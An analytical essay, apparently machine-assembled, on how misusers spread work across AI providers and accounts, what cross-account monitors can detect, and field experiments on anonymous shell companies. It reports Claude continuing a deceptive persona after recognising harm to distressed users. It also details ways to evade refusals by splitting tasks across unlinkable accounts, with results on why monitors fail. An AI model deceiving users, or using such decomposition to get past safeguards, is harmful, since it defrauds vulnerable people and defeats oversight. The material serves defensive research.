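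Users' messages used up an allowance, which they refilled with coins bought in the app. The studio also recruited real people, about one for every three AI personas, to make live video calls and follow users on social media so that the apps would seem authentic.

Anthropic's description of these roles suggests that the companies involved could see roughly the following:

| Company | Job | What it could see |
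|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude wrote the personas' messages and helped build the apps | Conversations and some of the developers' documents |
| Provider of a small model | Its model suggested replies for the hired people, scored faces for attractiveness, and checked photos and voice recordings | Parts of chats, photos and recordings |
| Provider of an image-editing model | Its model produced profile pictures | Portraits |
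| Apple and Google | Their app stores distributed the apps | Apps that looked unrelated and hid some features during review |

No single exchange with Claude showed the fraud. Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion or role-play app, whose users know that the character is artificial. They told Claude never to reveal that it was automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls, which a role-play app may also want so that its characters stay in role. The fraud depended on facts outside the conversation. The studio had promised its users real people and was charging them on that basis, so even a question about how someone's day went was part of the deception.

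In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still continued in character. Some of the users in these conversations had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

Reading many conversations together might have helped. The studio's software tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot, so their suspicion presumably showed in their messages. One user asking whether a character is real means little, but if hundreds of users of the same service ask, the service has probably not told them they are talking to a bot.

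Anthropic does not explain what first exposed the network. Most of the network's accounts came from Chinese relay networks, and Anthropic often closes such accounts through general checks for account abuse. The studio's programming work probably revealed the network's purpose, since its developer documents described features for getting past app store reviewers.

Anthropic calls the use of several providers deliberate, but the studio seems to have chosen each model to suit a task rather than to hide from AI companies. Claude could sustain long conversations, a small model was enough for short suggested replies, and images required another model because Claude does not generate them. An honest company might divide the work similarly. The studio did use relays to hide from Anthropic, but it would have needed them even if it had used only Claude.

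### Similar cases at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also reports that the company was increasingly disrupting people who appeared to use several models. One influence operation, probably from Russia, had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed to be meant for another company's video model. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to research ways of automating phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords) and wanted to run the automation on DeepSeek.

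According to Anthropic, one person running a fake-news operation in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid usage limits and detection. The operator used them to produce at least 1,500 headlines and as many descriptions of images to go with them. The operator probably then took the descriptions to another company's model because Claude does not generate images, rather than to evade detection.

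In another OpenAI case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign. OpenAI concludes in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that the operators had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

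OpenAI had the rejected plan and the later report but nothing from the stage in between. To fill part of the gap, its investigators searched the internet for a hashtag mentioned in the report and found posts that hardly anyone had viewed. The user's other reports described experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen models that the police ran on their own computers. OpenAI could not confirm those experiments, and it has no evidence that another model did the planning ChatGPT refused to do.

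The user exposed the campaign by bringing its paperwork to ChatGPT, and other operators have made the same mistake. OpenAI banned a network, very likely in Cambodia, that ran a romance scam against Indonesian men. The scammers used OpenAI's models to write to their victims and to produce daily reports listing the final payment they hoped to take from each victim, which they called the "kill". Because they used one provider for both tasks, OpenAI could see what the messages were for.

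A procurement manager in Moscow asked Claude for help with price requests, tender documents and supplier searches, all of which looked routine. But according to Anthropic, the manager also had Claude write briefings for a director, and these described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. An operator who kept such documents away from hosted models would be harder to find, and so less likely to appear in AI companies' reports.

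Google found that criminals were selling a toolkit on the dark web as a purpose-built AI for attacks, although it relied on public models such as Gemini, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. Even the buyers may not have known which companies were involved. The toolkit reached the models through stolen API keys. A provider can see who rightfully owns a stolen key but can't directly see who sold the toolkit or who bought it.

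Some people who appear at two providers may be replacing one with the other. In 2025 OpenAI confirmed that a person or group it had previously banned was the one Anthropic had described in a threat report, according to Axios. A tip from OpenAI about a user who kept returning to its platform led Anthropic to an account in Kenya that was producing political tweets in batches of 50. The Kenyan user may have switched to Claude after a ban from ChatGPT rather than planning to divide the work between them.

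Operators also divide work within a single provider. Cisco Talos researchers found in August 2026 that criminals often spread malicious projects over several sessions with AI coding assistants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking operator who used several ChatGPT accounts to obtain separate pieces of code, because the model refused openly malicious requests. The operator probably assembled the pieces elsewhere, but OpenAI could not verify what happened off its platform.

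An Iranian operator used free Claude accounts in 16 single-user organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the operator broke the work into smaller tasks and sessions. Anthropic held all of these requests and could connect them once it knew that the accounts belonged to one operator. When the requests are spread across different companies, no analyst can do this unless the companies compare their records.

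### Models that anyone can download

Comparing records would achieve little if people could switch to a model that no company monitors. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. No provider then receives the requests, so none can keep a record, close an account or warn a competitor.

Some operators switch models. Infosecurity Magazine reports that one abandoned a model that refused to help and finished the job with an "uncensored" one. In Mali, a person who was probably an independent consultant used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban on the account stopped the consultant's design work but not the surveillance.

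Distillation makes the problem worse because Anthropic's safeguards do not carry over to a model distilled from Claude. In Anthropic's research, such a model could gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. If the lab that distilled the model publishes it, anyone can download it and use those capabilities.

Yet many people work hard to get access to hosted models. The research platform's operator rebuilt its access within days. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. A campaign from the same infrastructure attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. According to Anthropic, another group exploited the demand for Claude by claiming to sell cheap access to it. Customers received answers from a different model, and the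 group stole their Anthropic login details.

Underground demand for stolen AI accounts and developers' credentials is growing, and prices more than doubled in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, which summarises Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). This also suggests that freely downloadable models don't serve criminals equally well, since few would pay those prices if they did.

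Some of these people may not need the strongest models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese operators who used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach ChatGPT. They wanted short social media comments and cartoons criticising American data centres and tariffs. A Chinese open-weight model could probably have written the comments, and OpenAI says it cannot determine why the operators chose an American one. They may have thought ChatGPT wrote better English or was easier to use.

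In May 2026, Anthropic discovered that a virologist had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The virologist used only Anthropic's weakest class of models because safeguards on the stronger ones blocked the research. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical and much less than a stronger model could have given, so the safeguards limited the help even though the researcher could continue. The researcher kept using a hosted service after losing access to its best models, which suggests that convenience mattered as well as capability.

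The strength of the objection depends on how much better hosted models are than downloadable ones at the hardest part of a project. The consultant in Mali used Claude for the engineering and local models to run the result. A Chinese defence researcher similarly used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences and connected the software to a model on an internal network. In both cases, Anthropic could see and interrupt the work done with Claude. If downloadable models become good enough to do that work too, cooperation between providers will affect fewer projects.

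For now, where a refused request goes next also affects whether Anthropic can warn another provider. The research platform first fell back on a competitor's model, so Anthropic had a company to warn. Anthropic has not said who runs the more permissive models the platform used after it returned. If the platform's operator runs them on its own computers, there is no other provider to warn.

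## What a provider can detect when it cannot link accounts

An account pool can hide a harmful project even from a provider that receives every request. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against thirty targets. Individual tasks looked like routine security work, and Anthropic recognised the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

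An analyst can do that after an attack, but a monitor meant to stop one has to do it within moments, for every request, without delaying legitimate customers. Several research groups have built such monitors and published encouraging results. In August 2026, a group at Johns Hopkins University showed how much those results depend on knowing which requests belong together.

### Grouping requests by account

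Brown and colleagues (2025) first measured how well a filter performs without any request history. They gave Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, single requests, some of which were parts of harmful questions. They scored it by the probability that it rates a random harmful request as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Llama Guard scored 0.60, and training it on examples of the same attack raised the score to 0.76.

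One stateful monitor keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from each account's history for a language model to judge together. Judging histories instead of single requests raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller one. Both judges produced many more false blocks when harmful requests made up only a small part of an attacker's history.

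### Looking across accounts

The later monitor by Brown and colleagues (2026) compares requests from different accounts, so it keeps its evidence when an attacker switches accounts. An ordinary filter first gives each request a suspicion score. The monitor then represents the request's meaning as a list of numbers and adds the request to the cluster of earlier ones it most resembles. If a cluster accumulates enough suspicion, a language model reads its most suspicious requests together and decides whether to refuse the newest one. Few requests reach this last step, so the monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

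The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks in ordinary coding and web traffic, and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its requests. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81 to 87% of the attacks and interrupted 2.4 to 3.1% of the harmless conversations. An ordinary filter caught 75% and interrupted a similar share of harmless conversations. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 66% of the attacks and the filter 55%, and each interrupted about 1.5% of the harmless conversations.

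At that rate, a provider with a million harmless conversations a day would interrupt nearly 15,000 of them. In real traffic, probably far fewer than one in a hundred conversations are harmful, and the monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. Brown and colleagues conclude that the monitor helps but does not solve the problem.

Clustering by meaning can also miss requests that serve one goal but concern different subjects. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang et al., 2026) gives the harmless example of someone building a robot who asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. An ordinary search for text similar to the battery question would mostly find other people's questions about batteries. Liao and colleagues trained a small model to retrieve requests that serve the same goal, and it did this better than much larger general-purpose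 models.

In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to traffic with no account information. They trained a model on thousands of harmful goals, each divided into parts, to place parts of the same goal close together. TwinGate blocks a new request if it lies close enough to an earlier one. If the new request is nearly identical to one it has already judged, TwinGate repeats the earlier decision, which keeps common harmless questions from triggering a false alarm through repetition.

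TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of harmful projects that were not in its training data. It also blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In one test, the first block came on average between the second and third requests, so the attacker already had one or two answers.

Such a system needs a large memory. One graphics processor could hold about six million past requests, roughly an hour of traffic at the 1,700 requests a second that TwinGate can handle. A provider can add hardware or merge similar old requests. Merging let the researchers store a quarter as many requests with little loss of accuracy. But TwinGate's developers accept that keeping users' data indefinitely would conflict with privacy principles.

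The tests of both cross-account systems used harmless traffic that mostly had little in common with the attacks. TwinGate's harmless examples came from general collections of instructions, and Brown and colleagues' came from everyday coding and web tasks. Detection is harder if many legitimate users ask for exactly what the attacker needs.

### Two situations that look identical

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the Johns Hopkins study, examines that harder case. Its lead author, Bowen Sun, also led the work on TwinGate.

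Sun and colleagues call a set of requests that the provider can link a linkable group. Safety depends on which answers reach the same person or group of people working together, which they call an access coalition. Linkable groups often don't match access coalitions. One person using twelve accounts that the provider cannot link is a single coalition spread over twelve groups. A relay's account is one group, but it may contain several hundred coalitions.

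Suppose that three accounts each ask for a piece of code, and that the pieces together make a harmful program. A single attacker might control the accounts and combine the answers on a private computer, or the accounts might belong to three programmers who have never met and who each need one piece for a legitimate project. The texts, accounts, timing and order of the requests would be the same in either case.

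A monitor that works from this information has to treat both worlds alike. Allowing all the requests lets the attack succeed in the first world, while blocking any of them turns away an innocent programmer in the second. A more capable monitor would not help, because it would start from the same information. Sun and colleagues prove that nothing else the provider computes from the requests, such as draft answers or readings of the model's internal activity, would help either. The provider also cannot learn from experience, since it does not find out whether the person behind a blocked request was an attacker.

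Real attackers often leave hints that their accounts are linked, such as similar wording or becoming active at the same time. The Johns Hopkins model allows a monitor to use all such hints, and the argument applies where they are not enough to link the accounts.

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested how soon that happens in real chat logs. The simulated attackers were distilling a model, so they should have been easier to notice than most. A monitor that looked for accounts whose requests shifted together caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

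Ordinary users can look coordinated too. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts send similar requests from several accounts. Khilar found that a campaign is visible only if it stands out more than every innocent group that week. When a few accounts tested a model on a standard set of maths questions, which is normal customer behaviour, they set off the alarm in about 80% of weeks.

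The successful tests also favored the monitor, because attackers held 14 to 50% of the monitored accounts. When attackers held 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. An attacker with fifty of a provider's 100,000 accounts would hold 0.05%.

Khilar also gives a formal limit, similar to the two-worlds argument. If in one week out of ten an innocent group behaves exactly as the attackers would, a provider that accepts false alarms in only 1% of weeks can catch at most 10% of such campaigns.

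### The cost of stopping an attack

Sun and colleagues calculate the best result any provider could achieve in this position. They assume an ideal provider that has unlimited computing power and recognises perfectly what each request would supply, but doesn't know who will combine the answers.

Suppose a harmful program needs four functions, and the attacker must get all four from the provider. Some legitimate users request the same functions for their own programs. The provider cannot tell their requests from the attacker's, so it can block the attacker's only by blocking theirs equally often. Withholding any one function is enough to stop the program, so the provider should withhold the one with the fewest legitimate requests.

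Let D be the number of legitimate requests that the provider must block to stop every task in this way. To find D, it takes the function with the fewest matching requests in each task and adds up those requests. Let B be the number of legitimate requests that it actually blocks, on average, during one attack campaign. Then:

minimum attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

A provider that is willing to block half of D stops half the attacks. It reaches this minimum by choosing at random, once for the whole campaign, whether to block every request for the chosen functions, with probability B/D, or none of them.

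"Attack success" here means the attacker's chance of completing whichever task the provider protects least well. The formula also rests on several assumptions:

- The attacker settles on the requests in advance and tries once for each function.
- The attacker needs every function in a task and has no other way to complete it.
- Nothing the provider can see distinguishes the attacker's request from the matching ones.
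- No request counts towards more than one task.
- The provider knows which function in each task has the fewest matching requests.

The last assumption favours the provider, but the one before it works against the provider because, without that assumption, one block could protect several tasks. Sun and colleagues found that the cost of full protection fell by about a quarter when tasks shared 80% of their functions.

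The study's simplest example has 91 tasks with 365 functions in total, and each function has one matching legitimate request. The provider can stop every task by withholding one function from each, but this also blocks 91 of the 365 legitimate requests, or 24.9%. If the provider may block no more than 1% of them, the limit is 3.65 requests, and attack success is 1 − 3.65/91, or about 96%.

Sun and colleagues then used a larger collection of 11,393 matching requests, with 10 to 53 for each function. In this collection D is 1,998, so full protection means losing 17.5% of the matching requests. By the same formula, limiting that loss to 1% leaves attack success at about 94%.

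A bigger customer base would not change these percentages. If every function had twice as many legitimate users, the provider could block twice as many requests under a 1% limit, but it would also need to block twice as many. An uneven spread of demand would help the provider much more. If one function in a task has hardly any legitimate users, the provider can withhold that function with almost no disruption to legitimate use, however popular the other functions are.

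### When legitimate users come back

The provider is much better off if legitimate users return under stable identities. Suppose one well-known customer makes all the matching legitimate requests for a function, while the attacker's request comes from an account the provider has never seen. The provider can then pick one function in each task and block the first request for it from any new account. The well-known customer loses only its first request, because after that the provider recognises the customer.

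With the 11,393 matching requests, this rule stops every attack at a cost of about 0.80% when the provider can recognise its regular customers, compared with 17.5% when every legitimate user is also unknown to it. The requests and attacks are the same in both cases.

Real customers would fall between these extremes. Sun and colleagues sampled hundreds of random arrangements in which some legitimate users shared recognisable groups. Under a 1% limit, median attack success was 80%, and nine out of ten arrangements had rates between 36% and 91%. Partial recognition therefore helps, but how much is hard to predict without knowing how a provider's own customers behave. Repeated attempts weaken the defence further. Even in the most favourable arrangement, attack success reached 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

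The rule's false blocks also all fall on new customers. A bank may find it normal to ask more of a new customer than of a client of ten years, but the same policy would be a larger burden for an AI provider that gains many new users every week.

### A test of ten policies

Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies, including one with no defence. A policy passed if it blocked at most 1% of matching requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic. These limits seem reasonable. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a monitor that judges one session at a time flagged 0.56% of 3,217 legitimate coding sessions, although a session gives a monitor more chances to make a mistake than a single request does.

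The researchers set each monitor's thresholds on one group of tasks and then tested it on others. The table gives the results for attackers who tried once.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matching requests blocked | Unrelated requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Filter based on word patterns | 94.6% | 1.32% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier | 100% | 0% | 0.50% |
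| TwinGate, adapted | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clustering across accounts, after Brown and colleagues (2026) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge that reads a running summary | 97.6% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| Judge that compares requests with known harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | 0% |
| Judge that reads a list of what users have asked for | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Matching of requests to known functions | 93.9% | 1.42% | 0% |
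| Exact record of functions supplied to all accounts | 0% | 22.3% | 0% |

The best policy within both limits stopped about one attack in forty. Three others did slightly better but blocked too many matching requests. On a second set of tasks, from families new to the monitors, every policy within the limits let at least 99% of attacks through. The judge with the running summary cut attack success to 2.5% on these tasks, but only by blocking 65% of matching requests.

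Most of the monitors could distinguish requests for the relevant functions from unrelated traffic, scoring about 0.97 to 0.99 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Misunderstanding the requests was therefore not the main reason they failed. They were much worse at telling the attacker's requests from the matching ones. Across 1,381 threshold settings on the second set of tasks, they typically blocked the attacker's requests only 1.03 times as often as the matching ones.

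The exact record in the last row is an idealised policy. The researchers gave it the exact function each request would supply, and it blocked any request that would complete a harmful set. When it combined requests from all accounts, it stopped every attack but blocked 22.3% of matching requests, because unrelated users often requested a complete set between them. When it kept a separate record for each account, it blocked no legitimate requests, but every attack from fresh accounts succeeded. Sun and colleagues also considered a monitor with information on which answers reach the same person, which would stop every attack without blocking any legitimate requests.

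### How far the result reaches

The test's design partly determined this outcome. The researchers treated each request for a function as the attacker's in turn, so that no monitor could succeed by recognising an attacker's style. That is a fair test if attackers can write exactly as legitimate users do. The operators who brought their status reports and lists of victims to ChatGPT were far less careful, and a monitor might do better against people like them.

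The results are also a poor guide to how well the individual monitors would work in practice. The four judges in the test all used the same small language model and read only the first 400 characters of a request. Nearly all the matching requests opened with a background passage longer than that, so the judges never saw the actual question in them. The adapted version of TwinGate read less than 5% of each request. After the researchers repaired it, it recognised the relevant functions better but still blocked nothing within the limits. The formula and the exact record, which do not depend on these details, are the stronger evidence.

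The researchers used only synthetic programming exercises, run in an isolated environment, and the protected service was DeepSeek's. Language models wrote the matching requests, so their number does not show how many real people would ask for the same functions. The researchers also kept only tasks in which every function had at least ten matching requests. This excludes tasks with one rare function that hints at their purpose, which a provider could stop most easily.

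Sun and colleagues had no data on how often attackers combine answers from unlinked accounts, because public records of AI traffic do not include what people do with the answers. Their study therefore shows what such an attacker could achieve, but not how many such attackers exist.

The 1% limit is also debatable because it covers only matching requests. In one test, these made up 0.061% of all legitimate traffic. With the exact record, blocking about a quarter of them could stop every attack while affecting roughly 0.016% of all legitimate requests. Sun and colleagues report this figure but argue that it understates how much the defence disrupts legitimate use.

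The burden falls on a small group. If the functions are useful in computer security, the people who lose a quarter of their requests will often be network defenders. A provider might reasonably accept that burden for a few extremely dangerous subjects, especially if it can exempt specialists whose identity and purpose it has checked, but the burden would be much harder to justify for ordinary programming.

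### Evidence from outside the requests

The study's limits apply to what a provider can work out from its own traffic. Sun and colleagues exclude outside evidence, such as a verified identity, and name several ways that such evidence or restrictions on access could change the result.

A provider can control how people use its answers. For example, it might let a model write and run code only inside a closed environment, where the provider can see what the finished program does, or give a customer access only to the tools that an approved project needs. The parts of a task then come together on the provider's computers, where a monitor can examine the result. This works better for software agents than for conversation, because a provider cannot control what a person does with an explanation of a laboratory method after reading it.

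A provider can also make new accounts harder to get or use. A fee, a waiting period or a low limit on new accounts is a small burden for a regular customer, who can keep one account for years, but an attacker who needs a new account for every request faces it each time. Such measures would also limit repeated attempts. Brown and colleagues (2025) likewise suggest stronger identity or payment checks to discourage disposable accounts. They add that opening many accounts and switching between them may itself create patterns that a provider can detect. A determined attacker with money can still pay a fee, however, while a student in a poor country may not be able to.

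Reliable account linking addresses the problem most directly, and it doesn't have to be complete. When Khilar gave the monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts, it could find 96 to 100% of all the accounts involved by looking for others that behaved similarly. Khilar set the thresholds with hindsight and gave the monitor the campaign's size, so a real provider should expect to find a smaller share. Still, the same monitor could not detect small campaigns well enough to be useful from the requests alone.

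Research on other kinds of manipulation suggests a similar limit. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) describes a method that first establishes that overall activity looks distorted, then checks which accounts repeatedly appear where the distortion occurs. The method works when the same recognisable accounts take part repeatedly. If each account appears only once, an investigator may know that manipulation took place but be unable to attribute it to anyone.

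A link is useful here only if it leads to the person who receives the answers. A genuine passport does not do that if it belongs to a relay operator or a nominee.

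## Field experiments that asked for anonymous companies and bank accounts

Financial regulators have long known that the person who shows a passport may be acting for someone else. Under FATF's rules, the firms that set up companies and the banks that hold companies' accounts should therefore identify the beneficial owner. Scandals don't show how often they comply, because the cases that come to light are not typical. Surveys reveal little more, since few firms will admit to breaking the rules.

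Sharman and two other political scientists, Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson, posed as customers instead. In 2011 and 2012 they wrote to thousands of company-formation firms, asked to set up a company while disclosing as little as possible, and recorded which documents each firm requested. About ten years later they repeated the experiment and also wrote to banks. Their experiments are the strongest evidence on how firms behave when the rules require them to identify their customers.

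### Twenty-one invented consultants

Many countries do not license company-formation firms, so there is no complete list of them. The researchers searched the web and found 3,773 firms in 182 countries, nearly half of them in the United States. They sent these firms 7,466 emails. Each email came from one of 21 invented consultants who wanted to form a company to limit legal liability, pay less tax and keep business confidential. The consultant asked what the company would cost and which identity documents the firm would need.

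Honest customers give the same reasons, so the researchers varied the risk in other ways. In the ordinary version, the consultant lived in one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. To suggest corruption, they wrote as a consultant from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea who advised on government procurement. To suggest terrorist financing, they wrote as a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other emails kept the ordinary customer but mentioned FATF's identification rules, warned of legal penalties, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

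The researchers randomly assigned each firm one version of the email, as in a drug trial. With thousands of firms, each version should reach a similar mix of large and small, careful and careless ones. If one version brings more demands for identification than another, the difference is very probably due to the email rather than the firms that received it.

A reply counted as compliant if the firm asked for a certified copy of a government-issued photo ID, usually a notarized copy of a passport's picture page. It counted as partly compliant if the firm accepted an uncertified copy or weaker proof, and as non-compliant if the firm asked for no identity documents. Refusals formed a separate group. Two people classified each reply, and a senior researcher settled any disagreement.

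### What the firms asked for

Of all the replies, 48% did not ask for certified identification, and 22% did not ask for any identity documents. Counts in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* by Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) imply that about a quarter asked for certified documents and slightly more than a quarter turned the customer away.

The 48% figure depends on a strict standard. An uncertified passport scan is easier to forge, but it still gives the police a lead. The 22% are more worrying because those firms collect no information that they could give the police. In an earlier round of enquiries, one firm had explained that "no information is taken, so none can be given".

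The table shows the results for each message in the international part of the experiment, as percentages of all emails sent. This part included only 63 American firms.

| Message | No identification required | Uncertified | Certified | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 8.7 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 44.9 |
| Signs of corruption | 8.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 53.6 |
| Signs of terrorist financing | 5.4 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 58.1 |
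| Mention of FATF's rules | 9.0 | 16.4 | 16.9 | 9.2 | 48.6 |
| Mention of penalties | 7.6 | 19.3 | 15.9 | 7.6 | 49.6 |
| Offer to pay extra | 6.0 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 49.9 |

Firms were as likely to offer an anonymous company to a customer who looked corrupt as to an ordinary customer. They were more careful with customers who showed signs of terrorist financing, but one firm still told such a customer that it could form the company anonymously "for an extra $25".

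International guidelines call for closer checks on riskier customers, yet fewer firms asked the two risky customers for certified documents than asked the ordinary one. Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, a summary of their journal article, describes the drop for corruption as alarming. Much of that drop, however, came from firms that did not reply. Among those that did, 34% asked the ordinary customer for certified documents, 33% asked the one who looked corrupt, and 37% asked the one who might have been financing terrorists. This comparison is less reliable than the randomised one, because different kinds of firms may have answered each message. It does suggest that the risk had more effect on whether firms replied than on what they asked for when they did.

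Firms do not seem to break the rules mainly out of ignorance. About 70% of firms in a later survey did not know the international standards, according to *Anonymous shell companies* by Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017). But firms that learned of the standards from the email were no more likely to follow them, and a warning about penalties did not significantly reduce anonymous offers. In the United States, saying in the email that the Internal Revenue Service enforced the rules reduced anonymous offers from 11.1% to 7.6% of emails. Firms may have found a national tax authority a more credible threat than a distant international body.

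When offered extra money, fewer firms asked for certified documents. Fewer also offered anonymity, though that drop could be due to chance.

### Tax havens and rich countries

The researchers also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer would have to email before one offered a company without asking for any identification. It is 1 divided by the share of emails that brought such an offer, so a share of 5% gives a count of 20. The count was about 25 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich countries. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered an anonymous company.

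American firms were particularly lax. Of the 1,722 in a separate US sample, only 10 asked for certified documents. Most never replied, but 41.5% of those that did asked for no identification. Firms in Delaware, Nevada and Wyoming are the most likely to sell companies to foreigners, and they were among the most willing to sell anonymous ones.

Allred and colleagues also found that tax havens did best, in a peer-reviewed analysis of part of the same data. Firms in tax havens asked for certified documents in reply to 36.5% of emails, compared with under 14% in rich countries and 9.6% in developing ones. Their figures give less support to the claim that poor countries do better than rich ones. Firms in developing countries offered anonymity less often than firms in rich countries, but they also asked for certified documents less often and ignored more of the emails.

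Regulation is a likely reason for the havens' lead. Sharman's team found that several countries that regulate formation firms had nearly perfect records, while the United States did not regulate them at the time. Tax havens are also mostly small and earn much of their income from selling companies, so being put on FATF's blacklist would hurt them badly, while a large, rich country has less to fear from it.

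Allred and colleagues compared the firms' behaviour with FATF's country assessments, which were based mainly on what the law said. The ratings for customer checks by banks and by formation firms predicted almost nothing. The rating for whether authorities can find a company's beneficial owner predicted slightly more, but explained less than 4% of the variation between countries.

A broader measure of the law was more useful. Findley and colleagues scored 61 jurisdictions on their rules against secrecy and money laundering. Among jurisdictions with at least ten replies in the experiment, the 2010 scores explained about 17% of the variation in how well firms complied, so stricter law was associated with better compliance to some extent. The United States was the most important exception, because its firms complied far less than its laws would suggest.

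### The same question ten years later

Governments tightened ownership rules considerably over the following decade, and some opened public registers of owners. In 2020 and 2021 the researchers sent about 5,400 more emails to formation firms. The table gives the results of both rounds as percentages of emails, including those to American firms.

| Result | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
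| No identification required | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| Uncertified identification | 10.2 | 9.1 |
| Certified identification | 9.7 | 5.6 |
| Refused | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| No reply | 60.5 | 61.9 |

A customer would now need about 10 attempts to find an anonymous company, down from 11. Findley and colleagues reported these results in a conference paper and consider the difference too small to rely on. The set of firms had also changed. Some had closed, others had opened, and a more thorough search may have turned up more firms that never answer foreigners.

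Requests for certified documents fell, but refusals rose by about the same amount, and a refusal also keeps an anonymous customer out. In each round, about 19% of emails led to an offer without certified identification (the first two rows combined). That share did not visibly improve over ten years of new rules.

### Writing to the banks

A launderer usually also needs a bank account for the company. Banks are far more closely regulated than formation firms, and some have paid fines of billions of dollars, so they have stronger reasons to be careful.

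Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Banking bad?*, published in the American Journal of Political Science, tested 5,000 internationally connected banks by sending them more than 15,000 emails asking to open a corporate account. Lying to a bank in writing can be a crime, so this time the researchers legally set up about a dozen companies around the world instead of inventing customers. They told the banks the truth about the companies, but not that the enquiries were part of a study.

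In the emails, a company's home country signalled its risk. According to Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), a conference draft of the study, companies from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh represented corruption, and those from the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles represented tax evasion. A trust and an unfinished company registration in Pakistan represented terrorist financing, while companies from Australia and New Zealand served as the baseline. The emails also gave the business's revenue as more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million, to test whether banks would accept more risk for a richer customer. Some added that the owner insisted on secrecy.

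The draft concluded that banks were "remarkably insensitive to risk". But the published study's abstract, reproduced in Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, describes banks as moderately responsive to risk but not to reward, and calls the effects small. The published version is the better guide, though in both versions the banks treated very different customers much alike.

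According to the draft, banks answered 22.7% of the emails. Only the Pakistani entities and the demand for secrecy clearly led to more refusals, and neither led banks to ask for the owner's identification more often. The researchers had asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the results, and most of the effects the scholars expected were much larger than those the experiment found.

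The researchers considered three explanations. The first is that banks weigh risk against profit, which predicts that they would respond to both, but a sixtyfold difference in revenue did not affect their responses. The second comes from behavioural economics, which studies how people depart from such calculations. It fits some of the results but in some cases predicts larger effects. The third has the most support, though the researchers call it only suggestive. It is that banks follow "organizational scripts", or fixed routines for common tasks. An employee with a checklist asks every applicant for the same papers, even though the rules call for judging each applicant individually.

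A checklist can also lead a bank to identify the wrong person. A research assistant wrote each company's emails, but one of the three professors owned the company. About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not say that the documents had to be the owner's. A bank that accepted the assistant's passport could have completed its form without learning who owned the company.

### Unanswered emails and unfinished sales

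The missing replies are the hardest results to interpret. If firms ignored suspicious customers on purpose, the rules worked better than the replies suggest. The researchers therefore sent a harmless enquiry to formation firms that had never answered, asking whether they were still in business, and more than 90% ignored that too. Before the bank experiment, about 75% of banks had ignored a similar enquiry. The researchers tried to telephone 95 of these banks, and more than three quarters were unreachable.

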